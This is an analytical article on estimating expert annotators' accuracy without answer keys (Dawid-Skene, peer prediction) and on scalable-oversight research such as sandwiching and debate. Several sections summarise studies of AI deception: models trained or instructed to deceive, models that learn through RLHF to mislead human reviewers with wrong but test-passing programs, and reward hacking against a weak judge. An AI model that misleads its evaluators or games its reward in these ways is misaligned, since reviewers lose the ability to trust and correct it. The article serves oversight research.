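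Before repeating a comparison, a laboratory could wait several weeks, rename the variables in a program or change the names in a medical case. Light changes are safer, because heavier rewriting might alter which answer is better. The laboratory should also swap the order of the two answers. This would expose an annotator who always picks the answer on the left and would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

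When annotators choose between two options, the laboratory can repeat some pairs and count how often each annotator gives the same answer. Suppose an expert departs at random from their own settled view 10% of the time. Two judgments of the same pair will then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the settled view is always right, the expert is 90% accurate. If a misconception makes it wrong on a fifth of the pairs, accuracy falls to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), but repeated judgments still match 82% of the time.

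Annotators also need to judge the same cases for a fair comparison. An annotator given two excellent proofs and two terrible ones can easily tell them apart and get a high index, while an equally good annotator given four similar proofs gets a low one. This is a problem for a laboratory that sends each item to whichever specialist is free.

An expert may also change their mind for a good reason. A mathematician who approves a proof in March and finds a gap in it in May has become more accurate, but the index counts the change as inconsistency. The laboratory could show the expert both verdicts and ask what changed. If the expert points to a specific false step, the May verdict is probably the one to keep.

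## Estimating expert accuracy from agreement and peer prediction

If an expert makes the same mistake both times they see a case, the repetition can't expose it, but a colleague who judges the case might. When several experts judge the same items, the pattern of agreement gives some evidence about who is right, even without an answer key. Statisticians use this pattern to estimate each expert's accuracy, and economists have designed payments based on it. The usual versions of both methods can fail badly when experts share a source of mistakes, such as a chatbot.

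### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entries. In their data, five anaesthetists rated the pre-surgery health of 45 patients on a four-point scale, using the same written forms. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

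The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each rating for each true answer. A strict mathematician might reject 20% of sound proofs and accept only 2% of flawed ones, which a single accuracy figure would hide. The model also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The probability that the true answer to an item is *k* is then proportional to:

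share of items whose answer is *k* × each annotator's chance of giving their rating if *k* is true, multiplied together

To use this formula, the analyst needs the confusion matrices, and to work out the matrices, the analyst needs the true answers. The solution is to start with a guess and improve it in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer, as *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) does.
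2. Compare each annotator's ratings with the provisional answers to estimate their confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to calculate how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Recalculate the matrices, treating the probabilities as fractions of an answer, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

This is an example of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes that EM finds only a locally best fit, so a bad starting point can lead to a bad result.

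Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and half of the true answers are "yes". The best annotator answers "yes" to an item and the other two answer "no". Step 3 gives "yes" a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and "no" a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of "no" is therefore only 51%, even though two of the three annotators chose it.

### Recovering three accuracies by hand

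For yes-or-no items, the calculation is simple enough to do without a loop if each annotator is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Let *p* be an annotator's accuracy and *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement of 1 and 2 = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 + *a*₁*a*₂) / 2

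Doubling the agreement and subtracting 1 therefore gives *a*₁*a*₂. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%:

*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48

*a*₁*a*₃ = 0.32

*a*₂*a*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves *a*₁²:

*a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

*a*₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6

*a*₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4

Converting back with *p* = (1 + *a*) / 2 gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, without anyone knowing a single right answer.

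Agreement between two annotators isn't enough to work out how accurate each one is. Agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers in medicine for this reason. A team with only two annotators needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two AI classifiers and used 400 human gold labels to set the loop's starting values.

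The square root could also be negative, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Three judges who are usually wrong can agree as often as three good ones, so the analyst has to assume that the group does better than chance. That assumption is normally safe, but less so for questions chosen because they mislead experts.

The estimates also need a lot of data. With 100 items, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about 5 points. If annotators 2 and 3 agreed on 67% of items instead of 62%, the estimate for annotator 1 would fall from 90% to 84%. If they agreed on 57%, the estimate would rise to an impossible 102%. With 1,000 items, typical chance variation would leave the estimate between about 88% and 93%.

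Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the loop often returns error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom believable. Their software can instead start from a weak assumption that annotators are right about 60% of the time. This assumption counts about as much as eight earlier ratings.

### Two copiers and one expert

Now suppose two annotators paste every item into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. The third is an expert who works alone and is right 90% of the time. The copiers always agree with each other, and each agrees with the expert on 66% of items (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The three products are therefore 1, 0.32 and 0.32:

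copier's *a* = √(1 × 0.32 / 0.32) = 1

expert's *a* = 0.32 / 1 = 0.32

| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each copier | 70% | 100% |
| Expert | 90% | 66% |

The full loop makes the same mistake, and a laboratory that trusted the result would dismiss the only person doing the work. The chatbot's answer wins every majority vote, so the copiers get a perfect record in the first round, and later rounds leave that record unchanged.

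Occasional copying can reverse the ranking. Suppose the first two annotators are 80% accurate on their own but use the chatbot for the same fifth of the items. Their true accuracy falls to 78%, but the formula estimates it at 85% and the expert's at 82%. Marketplaces forbid undisclosed chatbot use but struggle to detect it, so a laboratory can't rule out such copying.

Adding a fourth annotator can make shared mistakes detectable. Suppose a second expert, also 90% accurate, works independently. Comparing the first expert with the second expert and one copier puts the first expert's accuracy at 90%, while comparing the first expert with both copiers puts it at 66%. Estimates this far apart show that some annotators share mistakes, but not which ones. The same votes would arise if the supposed copiers were perfect judges and the two experts were right only 66% of the time and often made the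 same mistakes.

Mistakes also coincide when some items are harder than others. If every annotator gets all of the easy half right and 60% of the hard half, each is 80% accurate. Any two of them agree on 76% of items, so the formula overestimates their accuracy as 86%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) therefore adds terms for each item's difficulty and other features, similar to those in the GPQA audit that used 114 models. These terms can correct for hard items, but a misconception that most experts share would still look like the right answer.

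The model can work well when the analyst has some other evidence about the answers. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides by examining each slide several times. The method found the system's main errors without labels, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle. It combined the repeated readings with the system's initial assessment of each slide. This presumably helped, because a mistake repeated in every reading would otherwise look correct.

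### Paying people for what their reports predict

Dawid and Skene's model estimates accuracy after the work is done, whereas peer prediction is meant to give people a reason to work carefully and report honestly. It scores each person's report by how well it helps predict other people's reports.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why simply paying people to agree doesn't work. In their example, half of all products are good. Reviewers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the others. After a bad experience, a reviewer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a good one. A reviewer who is paid for matching the next report can therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

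Under their scheme, the reviewer reports only the experience. The organiser uses this report to calculate how likely another reviewer is to report "good" or "bad", then pays the logarithm of the probability of the report that the other reviewer actually gives. The chance that the other report is good is 71% after a "good" report and 54% after a "bad" one. The reviewer with the bad experience now expects a score of −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying. The organiser can add a constant to make payments positive, and multiply the scores to make careful work worth the effort.

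Honesty is a reviewer's best choice if everyone else is honest. But if all the reviewers agree to report "good" regardless of what they think, each scores log 0.71, or about −0.34, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 for honest reviewers in this example. The organiser also has to know the probabilities in advance, for example from past reviews, and a laboratory rarely has such a record for a new specialist subject.

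The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the organiser to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The answer earns:

log (share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it)

The score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who don't hold an opinion tend to underestimate how common it is. Someone who expects others to answer honestly and predict sensibly can expect to score highest by answering honestly.

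Suppose 30% of mathematicians say a proof contains a gap, but everyone predicted that 15% would. Reporting the gap scores log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69, while approving the proof scores log(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19. A laboratory would want this result if the minority had noticed something subtle. But the minority would also score 0.69 if they had copied a false objection from a chatbot and nobody expected so many to do so.

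Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the score in several studies, mostly by asking people whether they recognised things. People know whether something looks familiar, so these studies test honesty more than expertise. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects closer to expert work, including medical diagnoses and chess. Such projects would be useful for auditing annotators only if they tested whether high scorers are right more often than their colleagues.

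### Qiu, Carroll and Allen's score

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. One participant, the source, answers a question. A separate model then predicts the answer of another participant, the target, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source earns:

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

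If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. It scores 0 if the probability doesn't change, and -0.69 if the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Each participant takes a turn as source and target with every other, and the scores are added up. Qiu and colleagues call the predicting model the "expert", but it can be much weaker than the participants, so "predictor" is a clearer name here.

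Their main theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and predictors have the same initial beliefs about how everyone's private answers are distributed and related. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for participants to report their private answers and for predictors to report their true probabilities, so nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

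The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and altering an answer can't add information about what someone else thinks. But some alterations lose no information, so if all participants swapped "yes" and "no" and the predictors knew it, everyone would score the same as before. "Honest" means reporting what one believes, so an expert with a misconception maximizes their expected score by reporting it.

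Real experts don't share a prior. Physicians trained in different countries may disagree about how often their colleagues would prescribe a drug. A further theorem allows for this if the numbers of participants and predictors are both at least:

(16*V* / ε) × log (*V* / ε + *K* / δ)

*V* measures how much beliefs vary, ε is the most anyone can expect to gain by lying, *K* is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *V* = 1, ε = 0.1, *K* = 2 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires more than 600 specialists and more than 600 predictors. The predictors can be models, but few branches of mathematics have 600 specialists willing to grade the same proofs. Smaller groups might still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

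### Training and judging models with a weak predictor

The experiments used about 37,000 questions from subjects including mathematics, medicine and law, with the answer keys hidden from the scoring system. For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original 8B model answer questions, with one instructed to deceive. A predictor with 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy.

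Training on an AI judge's ratings worked less well than training with the small predictor, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. This result is impressive, but three of the four participants were honest, and the damaged model presumably still had much of the knowledge it had learned to misreport. Teaching a model something new would be a harder test.

Qiu and colleagues also compared how well AI judges and peer prediction tell honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold. They found a similar trend with a model that ordinary RLHF had trained to mislead people without being told to.

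Their explanation is that a predictor who could answer the question alone gains little from the source. A weak predictor relies on the source much more, so a helpful answer is rewarded more and a misleading one is penalized more.

The results for correctness are less favourable to peer prediction. This table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right, for participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

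| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so how the methods compare matters more than how large the correlations are. The weak predictors beat equally weak judges, but the strongest judge beat every predictor. With the 7B predictor, worse answers tended to get better scores. A laboratory with a capable judge it can trust would therefore do better to use that judge than a predictor.

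The results also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across different areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Some of the experts whom laboratories find hardest to check are in the subjects where this method did worst.

### People who share a source

All the participants in these experiments were models. Paid experts can talk to each other or consult the same chatbot, and the incentive theorem doesn't cover cases where everyone can see a second source of answers.

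Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions and can either work, with independent 90% accuracy, or copy a chatbot with 70% accuracy. If the predictor has learned how their answers are related, their expected scores are:

| | Colleague works | Colleague copies |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Copies | 0.05 | 0.69 |

An annotator should work if their colleague does, as the theorem would suggest. But if the colleague copies answers from the popular chatbot, copying pays about 14 times as much as working. Two copiers also earn about three times as much as two honest experts, and they don't need to coordinate as long as each guesses that the other will use the same chatbot.

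Qiu and colleagues studied a related problem by varying the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7B predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three models were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones. With a 0.36B predictor, the honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues describe protection against collusion as an open problem. Their deceptive models all followed the same instruction to deceive, but annotators who copy one chatbot would agree with each other much more closely than those models did.

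Human preference data gives a more direct test of the copying problem. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two ordinary labelers and two experts. It found that GPT-4's choices were more informative about human choices than one expert's choices were about another's. An ordinary peer-prediction payment could therefore reward an expert for copying GPT-4.

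To remedy this, they propose that the laboratory ask a chatbot the same questions and group the questions by its answer. Within a group, an annotator earns points when their answer matches a colleague's on the same question and loses points when their answers to two different questions match. If the chatbot chose answer A for every question in the group, two annotators who copied it would always match in both comparisons, so their points would cancel and they would score zero.

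Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time and the right answers are evenly split between A and B, the experts' answers to different questions in the same group match only 55% of the time. Their score is the difference, 27 points. In the earlier example with two copiers and one expert, everybody scores zero because the expert has no independent colleague to agree with, so the laboratory needs at least two people who answer the questions themselves.

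Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real labelers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. They then measured how often a randomly chosen real labeler outscored a randomly chosen cheater. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Average result | Result at the bottom 10% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
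| Bonus and penalty, without the chatbot | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Bonus and penalty, grouped by chatbot answer | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The 10th percentile reflects unfavourable mixes of cheaters. It is below 0.5 for the first three methods, so they sometimes ranked cheaters above the people doing the work. Dawid-Skene often did better than the new method when nobody copied a chatbot.

This test is probably the closest of these to a laboratory's problem, because it uses human judgments of AI answers and includes experts. But the cheaters were artificial, and both they and the researchers used GPT-4. When the two sides used different models, the laboratory's answers often explained much less of the copying. Zhang and colleagues also assume that cheaters skip the work on some or all items. An expert who works out an answer but then defers to the chatbot when unsure is harder to catch. Because the test measured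 whether labelers made an effort, it doesn't show whether high-scoring experts were more accurate than low-scoring ones.

Better chatbots would make the method weaker. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, the two experts' answers to different questions would match 76% of the time, and their score would fall from 27 points to 6. The experts would be no less accurate, but the laboratory would need many more questions to distinguish them from copiers.

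Seed questions, which have known answers, can help settle whether experts who agree are also right. In the example with two copiers, the algebra rates both at 100%, so one wrong answer to a seed question would disprove that rating. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get all ten of ten seed questions right only about 3% of the time, provided they are as hard for it as the ordinary work. If an expert misses one, the laboratory could give that expert's items to another specialist, chosen at random and not told who else is grading them.

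## What sandwiching and debate experiments offer for auditing experts

A researcher auditing a mathematician faces much the same problem as someone supervising an AI model that knows more than they do. Each has to judge answers they couldn't have produced, using explanations they only partly understand. Researchers in scalable oversight have run experiments on this problem for several years. In most of them, the more knowledgeable party is a model, but a laboratory could try many of the same methods on people, and one of the main studies used people.

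### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching" in 2021, using a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues discuss one of Cotra's examples in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people without medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice. They can't consult a clinician or the medical literature, so they might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers the model gives consistently.

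A laboratory can't use this design unchanged to audit its clinicians, because the clinicians decide whether the experiment has succeeded. If they all believe an outdated rule about a drug, they will fail a participant who got the correct rule from the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which applies the design to non-experts directing a model to build software, still measures success by how close they come to what experts would achieve.

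Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, or from QuALITY, whose questions are about long stories. On QuALITY, participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. In both tasks, they could question a model that often gave wrong answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
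| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five, but left out the best performer on each task because that person beat the model without its help. This kept the participants' unaided performance below the model's, as sandwiching requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

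No experts took part, because the benchmarks' answer keys replaced them. Some answers in MMLU's key are wrong, so participants may have lost points for a few correct answers.

Talking to the model also made people surer of themselves. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 81% of those. A researcher could become overconfident in the same way after a long, helpful conversation with an expert.

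Some of the participants' techniques would carry over to an audit. Participants found it useful to ask the model about each option separately and clear its memory in between, so that it couldn't make its later answers fit its first. A laboratory can't clear a chemist's memory, but it could ask a different chemist about each option.

A laboratory could avoid the circularity by having experts judge items whose right answers don't depend on expert opinion, such as seed questions or proofs with planted errors. Researchers who don't know the answers would then question the experts and try to find their mistakes. If a method of questioning works on these items, the laboratory has some reason to use it on items that nobody can check, though less reason if those items are also harder.

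### Debate with human experts

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. Debate is meant to let a judge who knows less than the debaters find the truth, because lying should be harder than exposing a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them students on New York University's debating team. They argued over questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, and were experts only in that they had read the story and the judge hadn't. Each defended one of two answers and could reveal short passages, which software marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

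For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. This resembles an ordinary audit, in which a researcher asks one expert to explain a verdict. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate didn't help, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of single-adviser sessions. GPT-4 was worse than people at finding useful quotations and at defending a wrong answer.

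The single-adviser sessions also give a rough idea of what happens when a researcher overrules a good expert. Judges were wrong in 40% of the sessions in which the adviser defended the wrong answer, so they must have been right in about 88% of the others. Real experts defend wrong answers much less than half the time. If judges did equally well with an expert who is right on 90% of questions, their own accuracy would be:

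0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85

A researcher who accepted every answer from the expert would be right 90% of the time. The estimate from the single-adviser sessions is probably too pessimistic, because these advisers were trying to win, and an honest expert who has made a mistake would usually hand over the evidence. Judges failed to get a key piece of evidence from the adviser in 52% of the single-adviser sessions they got wrong.

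Debates tended to fail for other reasons. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases, which would be an easy rule to copy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs, compared with 78% after questioning a single AI adviser. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

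Khan and colleagues also screened their judges, keeping 21 of 30 people based on how well the candidates agreed with each other and how good their explanations were. They deliberately avoided using the answer key, so this is a rare example of screening under the conditions that a laboratory faces with experts. Selecting for agreement could still have favoured people who shared a mistake, but the risk was small here because the judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand.

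### Debate results from 2025 and 2026

Judges have no prior opinions about fictional characters they have never heard of. To study judges who do have prior opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued about factual claims and cited sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates, but fell from 61% to 60% after sessions with a single adviser.

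In the published breakdown, people with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when the adviser didn't. Researchers who question one expert at a time should expect to accept many of that expert's mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in a setting closer to expert work. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people don't know about, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. About half of the 507 participants held a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after a session with a single adviser.

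The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started 10 points below the adviser group, and people who are partly guessing tend to move back towards 50% on a second attempt. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65%. Group discussion among judges after the debate did not improve the result.

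| Study | Who argued | Evidence | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No special access to sources | 58% | 49% |

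Debate had an advantage of about ten points, except with GPT-4. But accuracy after a debate was much lower in the studies where judges had no verified quotations. The lack of quotations is a plausible cause, but it may not be the actual one because the studies differ in many other ways. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story to fit the wrong answer. In an expert audit, the equivalent of a verified quotation would be a passage in a pharmacy standard or a calculation that the researcher can repeat.

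Replacing the human judge with a model is riskier. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches, sometimes the right side's and sometimes the wrong side's, to be longer, to contain more jargon or logical fallacies, or to rely on a claim the judge had seen early. Across 369 judges, verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. The team kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller.

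Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier. A laboratory could avoid this problem by showing half of its judges the experts' arguments in one order and the other half the reverse order.

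### When approval becomes the reward

Training a model to win people's approval can make its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer QuALITY questions and write programs, then asked people whether the output was correct. Students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run the code.

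The students accepted 30% of the models' wrong programs before the models were trained and 48% afterward. On QuALITY questions, where people had three minutes, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment. Training barely improved the models' accuracy on either task.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate hurried reviewers. They had noticed that people usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest ones. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied even more on their own tests, and some of its wrong programs passed all of those. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct programs instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

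An expert whose pay depends on a reviewer's approval has a similar incentive, and can respond to it without intending to deceive. Over a few hundred tasks, a physician could learn which explanations come back with questions. Wen and colleagues studied only models, so applying their finding to experts is an inference. If it is right, bonuses should depend on how experts perform on seed questions or planted errors instead.

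Debate can reduce the problem in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics questions with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, it got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the stronger model was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the judge also read a critique, it stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

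At first, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. The limit also stops a critic from properly explaining a complicated objection, which would be a serious problem for a mathematician who has found a subtle gap. Requiring experts to point to one step may be a better restriction than a word count.

### Two experts and one disputed step

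Irving and colleagues' original proposal was stricter than most of these experiments because the judge would decide only one small part of the argument, and that decision would settle the whole debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a mathematical version in which one side makes a claim about each step of a computation, the other can stop at any claim it disputes, and the judge rules only on that claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect.

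These results are about idealised computations. Nobody seems to have tested the following version on human experts, so it is only an illustration:

1. Two experts judge the same proof or diagnosis separately and give their reasons.
2. If they disagree, each names the decisive step, a claim that would change their verdict if it turned out the other way.
3. They reply to each other in writing until they have one claim that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and both agree that it settles the matter.
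4. A researcher who doesn't know which expert is which judges only that claim.

Suppose the item is a 30-page proof. Expert A accepts it. Expert B rejects it and points to page 14, which states that 2ⁿ is greater than n² for every positive whole number n. A replies that the statement is careless but harmless, because the argument needs it only when n is at least 5. The experts now disagree only about where the proof uses the inequality. B points to page 16, which applies it to n = 3. The researcher can see this on the page and work out that 2³ is 8 and 3² is 9. If both experts agree that the proof depends on this case, the researcher can tell that B is right without understanding the rest of the proof.

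The exchange in step 3 matters because a false statement doesn't always invalidate a proof. If the researcher had checked only page 14, B would have won even if A had been right about where the proof used the inequality.

The same procedure could work when physicians disagree about whether a drug is safe for a patient. They might trace the disagreement to whether the patient's kidney function is below the limit on the drug's label, and a researcher can look up both numbers. The detective study by Liu and colleagues offers some indirect support for concentrating on evidence of this kind. Judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though the first group may just have read more carefully.

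Suppose the physicians disagree about whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is fluid or an old scar. They have found the decisive step, but seeing the difference takes years of practice. The researcher could ask them to break it down further, for example by asking whether the shadow was already there on last year's X-ray. If that doesn't help, the laboratory can send the image to a third specialist, who answers one narrow question without reading either argument. This still costs less than a full review, but the researcher is again relying on an expert's opinion.

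Some disagreements have no decisive step. One physician may find a diagnosis likely because of ten weak signs, and another may give each sign slightly less weight. Asking them to name the step where they disagree would force them to invent one. The same can happen when both experts find a long argument suspicious but neither can find the flaw.

Whether the researcher should decide at all depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose one expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and the other on 80%, with independent mistakes. They disagree on 26% of items:

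0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

The better expert is right in 69% of these disagreements (0.18 / 0.26). If the laboratory knows who that is, a researcher who judges fewer than 69% of disputed steps correctly should defer to that expert. A researcher who judges 90% of them correctly would raise the accuracy of the final labels to about 95% (0.72 + 0.26 × 0.9). In the debate experiments, judges with verified quotations scored well above 69%, while those in the study by Carro and colleagues scored below it.

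In this example, both experts give the same wrong answer on another 2% of items, so the procedure never begins for those. That percentage could be much higher if the experts share misconceptions.

### How experts differ from models

An AI debater will defend whichever answer the researchers assign to it. Experts usually defend what they believe, so their mistakes are mostly honest and they have less reason to hide evidence than the advisers in these experiments did. An expert who secretly used a chatbot is an exception. That person may be unable to explain the answer, and questions about the decisive step might reveal this.

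Assigning sides could be useful with people too, because it produces an argument even when everyone agrees. A laboratory could pay one expert to attack an answer that two colleagues have accepted. In Humanity's Last Exam, a pharmacist assigned to attack the one-hour limit for ampules would have had a reason to check the official standard.

Career concerns also affect how experts argue. A physician can lose a licence for dangerous advice, which encourages care, but may also defend a weak step because conceding it would be embarrassing. A junior mathematician may give way to a famous one. Hiding the experts' names from each other would reduce both problems, except in fields so small that experts recognise each other's style. Pay also matters, since an expert on an hourly rate gains from a long dispute and one on a flat fee gains from conceding quickly.

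Researchers can run a thousand copies of a model, clear their memories and ask them all the same question, whereas a narrow branch of mathematics may have only a handful of qualified experts. But the copies share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, for example, the debater and critic were the same model.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate. In panels made up of one model, judges in the minority who held the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with varied personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Two experts from the same research group may resemble copies of one model. Peer prediction fails for a similar reason when colleagues share a source. Choosing experts who trained in different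 places probably helps in both cases.

### When models know more than the experts

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and for some questions there aren't any. Liu and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. No mathematician could have written the answer key for this problem, to which OpenAI published a solution in September 2026.

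Mathematicians can still check a solution they couldn't have found. But they now know less than the model they are checking, just as the researchers knew less than the mathematicians. Suppose a model's proofs are right 99% of the time and a mathematician judges each proof correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 proofs, the mathematician rejects 95 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so about five in six rejections are mistakes. A laboratory that noticed this might start ignoring the mathematician, and would then miss the 95 errors the mathematician caught.

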